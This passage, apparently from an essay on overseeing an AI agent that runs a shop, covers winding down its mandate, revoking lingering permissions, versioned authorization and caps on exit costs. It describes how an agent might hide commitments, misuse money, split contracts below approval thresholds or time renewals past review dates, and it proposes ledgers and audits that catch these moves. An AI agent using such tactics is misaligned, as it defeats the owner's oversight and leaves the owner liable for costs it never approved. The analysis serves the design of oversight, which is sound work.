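The old agent knows the most about the shop, so it may be able to close the shop at the lowest cost. The owner might reasonably let it do so if the agent was honest but bad at choosing stock. The US clause similarly leaves most of the work to the terminated contractor, but the official can require the contractor to get approval for its settlements, or take over its rights under the subcontracts and settle them directly.

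If the owner suspects that the agent has misused money or hidden commitments, someone else should take over. This could be an employee, an accountant or a different agent, preferably one built on another company's model. The old agent could still answer questions, but without the power to pay, sign or contact outsiders, and its replacement should check its answers against bank records and information from suppliers.

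Kaul and colleagues propose a system that issues a signed receipt for each action, identifying the permission and the version of the owner's rules that applied. Whoever closes the shop could use these receipts to list the contracts the agent had signed. The receipts would not show a promise the agent made during a phone call unless the system also recorded what the agent said.

### Permissions that outlive the mandate

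When the wind-down starts, the owner has to cancel the permissions that came with the old mandate, because they may not end by themselves. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents in commercial or public use and found that some approvals can outlast the task and session for which the user gave them.

Queued actions are another problem. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes giving an agent's authority a version number that changes whenever the authority does. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which changes the version to 42. The system then rejects the old order, which needs a fresh approval. Shajari tested this only in scripted scenarios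 with a simulated broker.

For a shop, the start of the wind-down would create a new version, and a stock order from the night before would not go out without another approval. But this works only if the check happens where the order leaves the shop's systems, so it cannot stop standing orders or charges to stored cards. The owner therefore has to do several things directly:

- Withdraw the agent's power to sign, hire and order, and tell regular suppliers, who may otherwise still be entitled to rely on its apparent authority.
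- Cancel payment cards and standing orders, after making a list of the bills that still have to be paid.
- Cancel scheduled tasks, saved approvals and any permissions the agent passed on to other agents.
- Move every account to an address the owner controls, and only then close the agent's mailbox.

Whoever carries out the wind-down should receive new, narrower permissions instead of inheriting the old ones. This applies to the old agent too, if the owner keeps it for the job.

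### What these limits cost

Suppliers charge for the right to leave because they take on the risk of losing the customer. US rules for multi-year contracts are based on the same assumption. Defense agencies may use these contracts for supplies only if doing so saves significant money compared with annual contracts or, under the overhaul text, brings needed stability to the defense industry. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also describes longer contracts as a way to attract firms that would not compete for smaller quantities, especially when starting production is expensive. A buyer that insists on short contracts can therefore expect fewer offers. These rules reflect officials' expectations and do not measure the size of the effects.

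An agent can find out how much the right to exit adds to its own shop's prices by asking each supplier for two quotes, one for a year and one that the owner can end at the review. Defense officials sometimes request annual and multi-year offers for the same reason, although according to the regulation, preparing both creates extra work. The comparison is probably worth the trouble for large contracts, but it would not be for a $200 order.

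A cap also blocks some good deals. In the earlier example of the only available lease, the shop was worth $100,000 before exit cost, and there was a 20% chance of losing $112,500 by closing. Opening it was therefore worth $77,500 on average, but a $50,000 cap would forbid it. Letting the owner approve exceptions is better than a rigid limit as long as exceptions stay rare, since approving every request would amount to having no cap.

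Splitting commitments is the easiest way around a limit on individual contracts. If the agent needs permission for any exit cost above $10,000, it can sign five contracts with exit costs of $9,000 each. It may do this without intending to evade anything, because small contracts go through faster. US procurement rules forbid officials to break up a purchase just to stay below certain thresholds, which suggests the temptation is familiar. A cap on the running total of exit costs counts the five contracts together, provided all the owner's agents share one ledger. If each of four sub-agents has its own $50,000 cap, the owner could still owe $200,000.

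An agent can also time commitments so that their cost falls just after the review date. Suppose the review is on January 15, and the owner can leave a contract for free that day, but it renews for a year on January 16. The contract adds nothing to a total calculated for the review date, yet an owner who postpones the review by a week will owe another year's fees. The ledger should therefore show the cost of closing at the end of each of the next 12 months as well as on the review date. The owner could also ask a few randomly chosen suppliers each quarter what the shop has promised them, since a commitment missing from the ledger does not count towards any cap.
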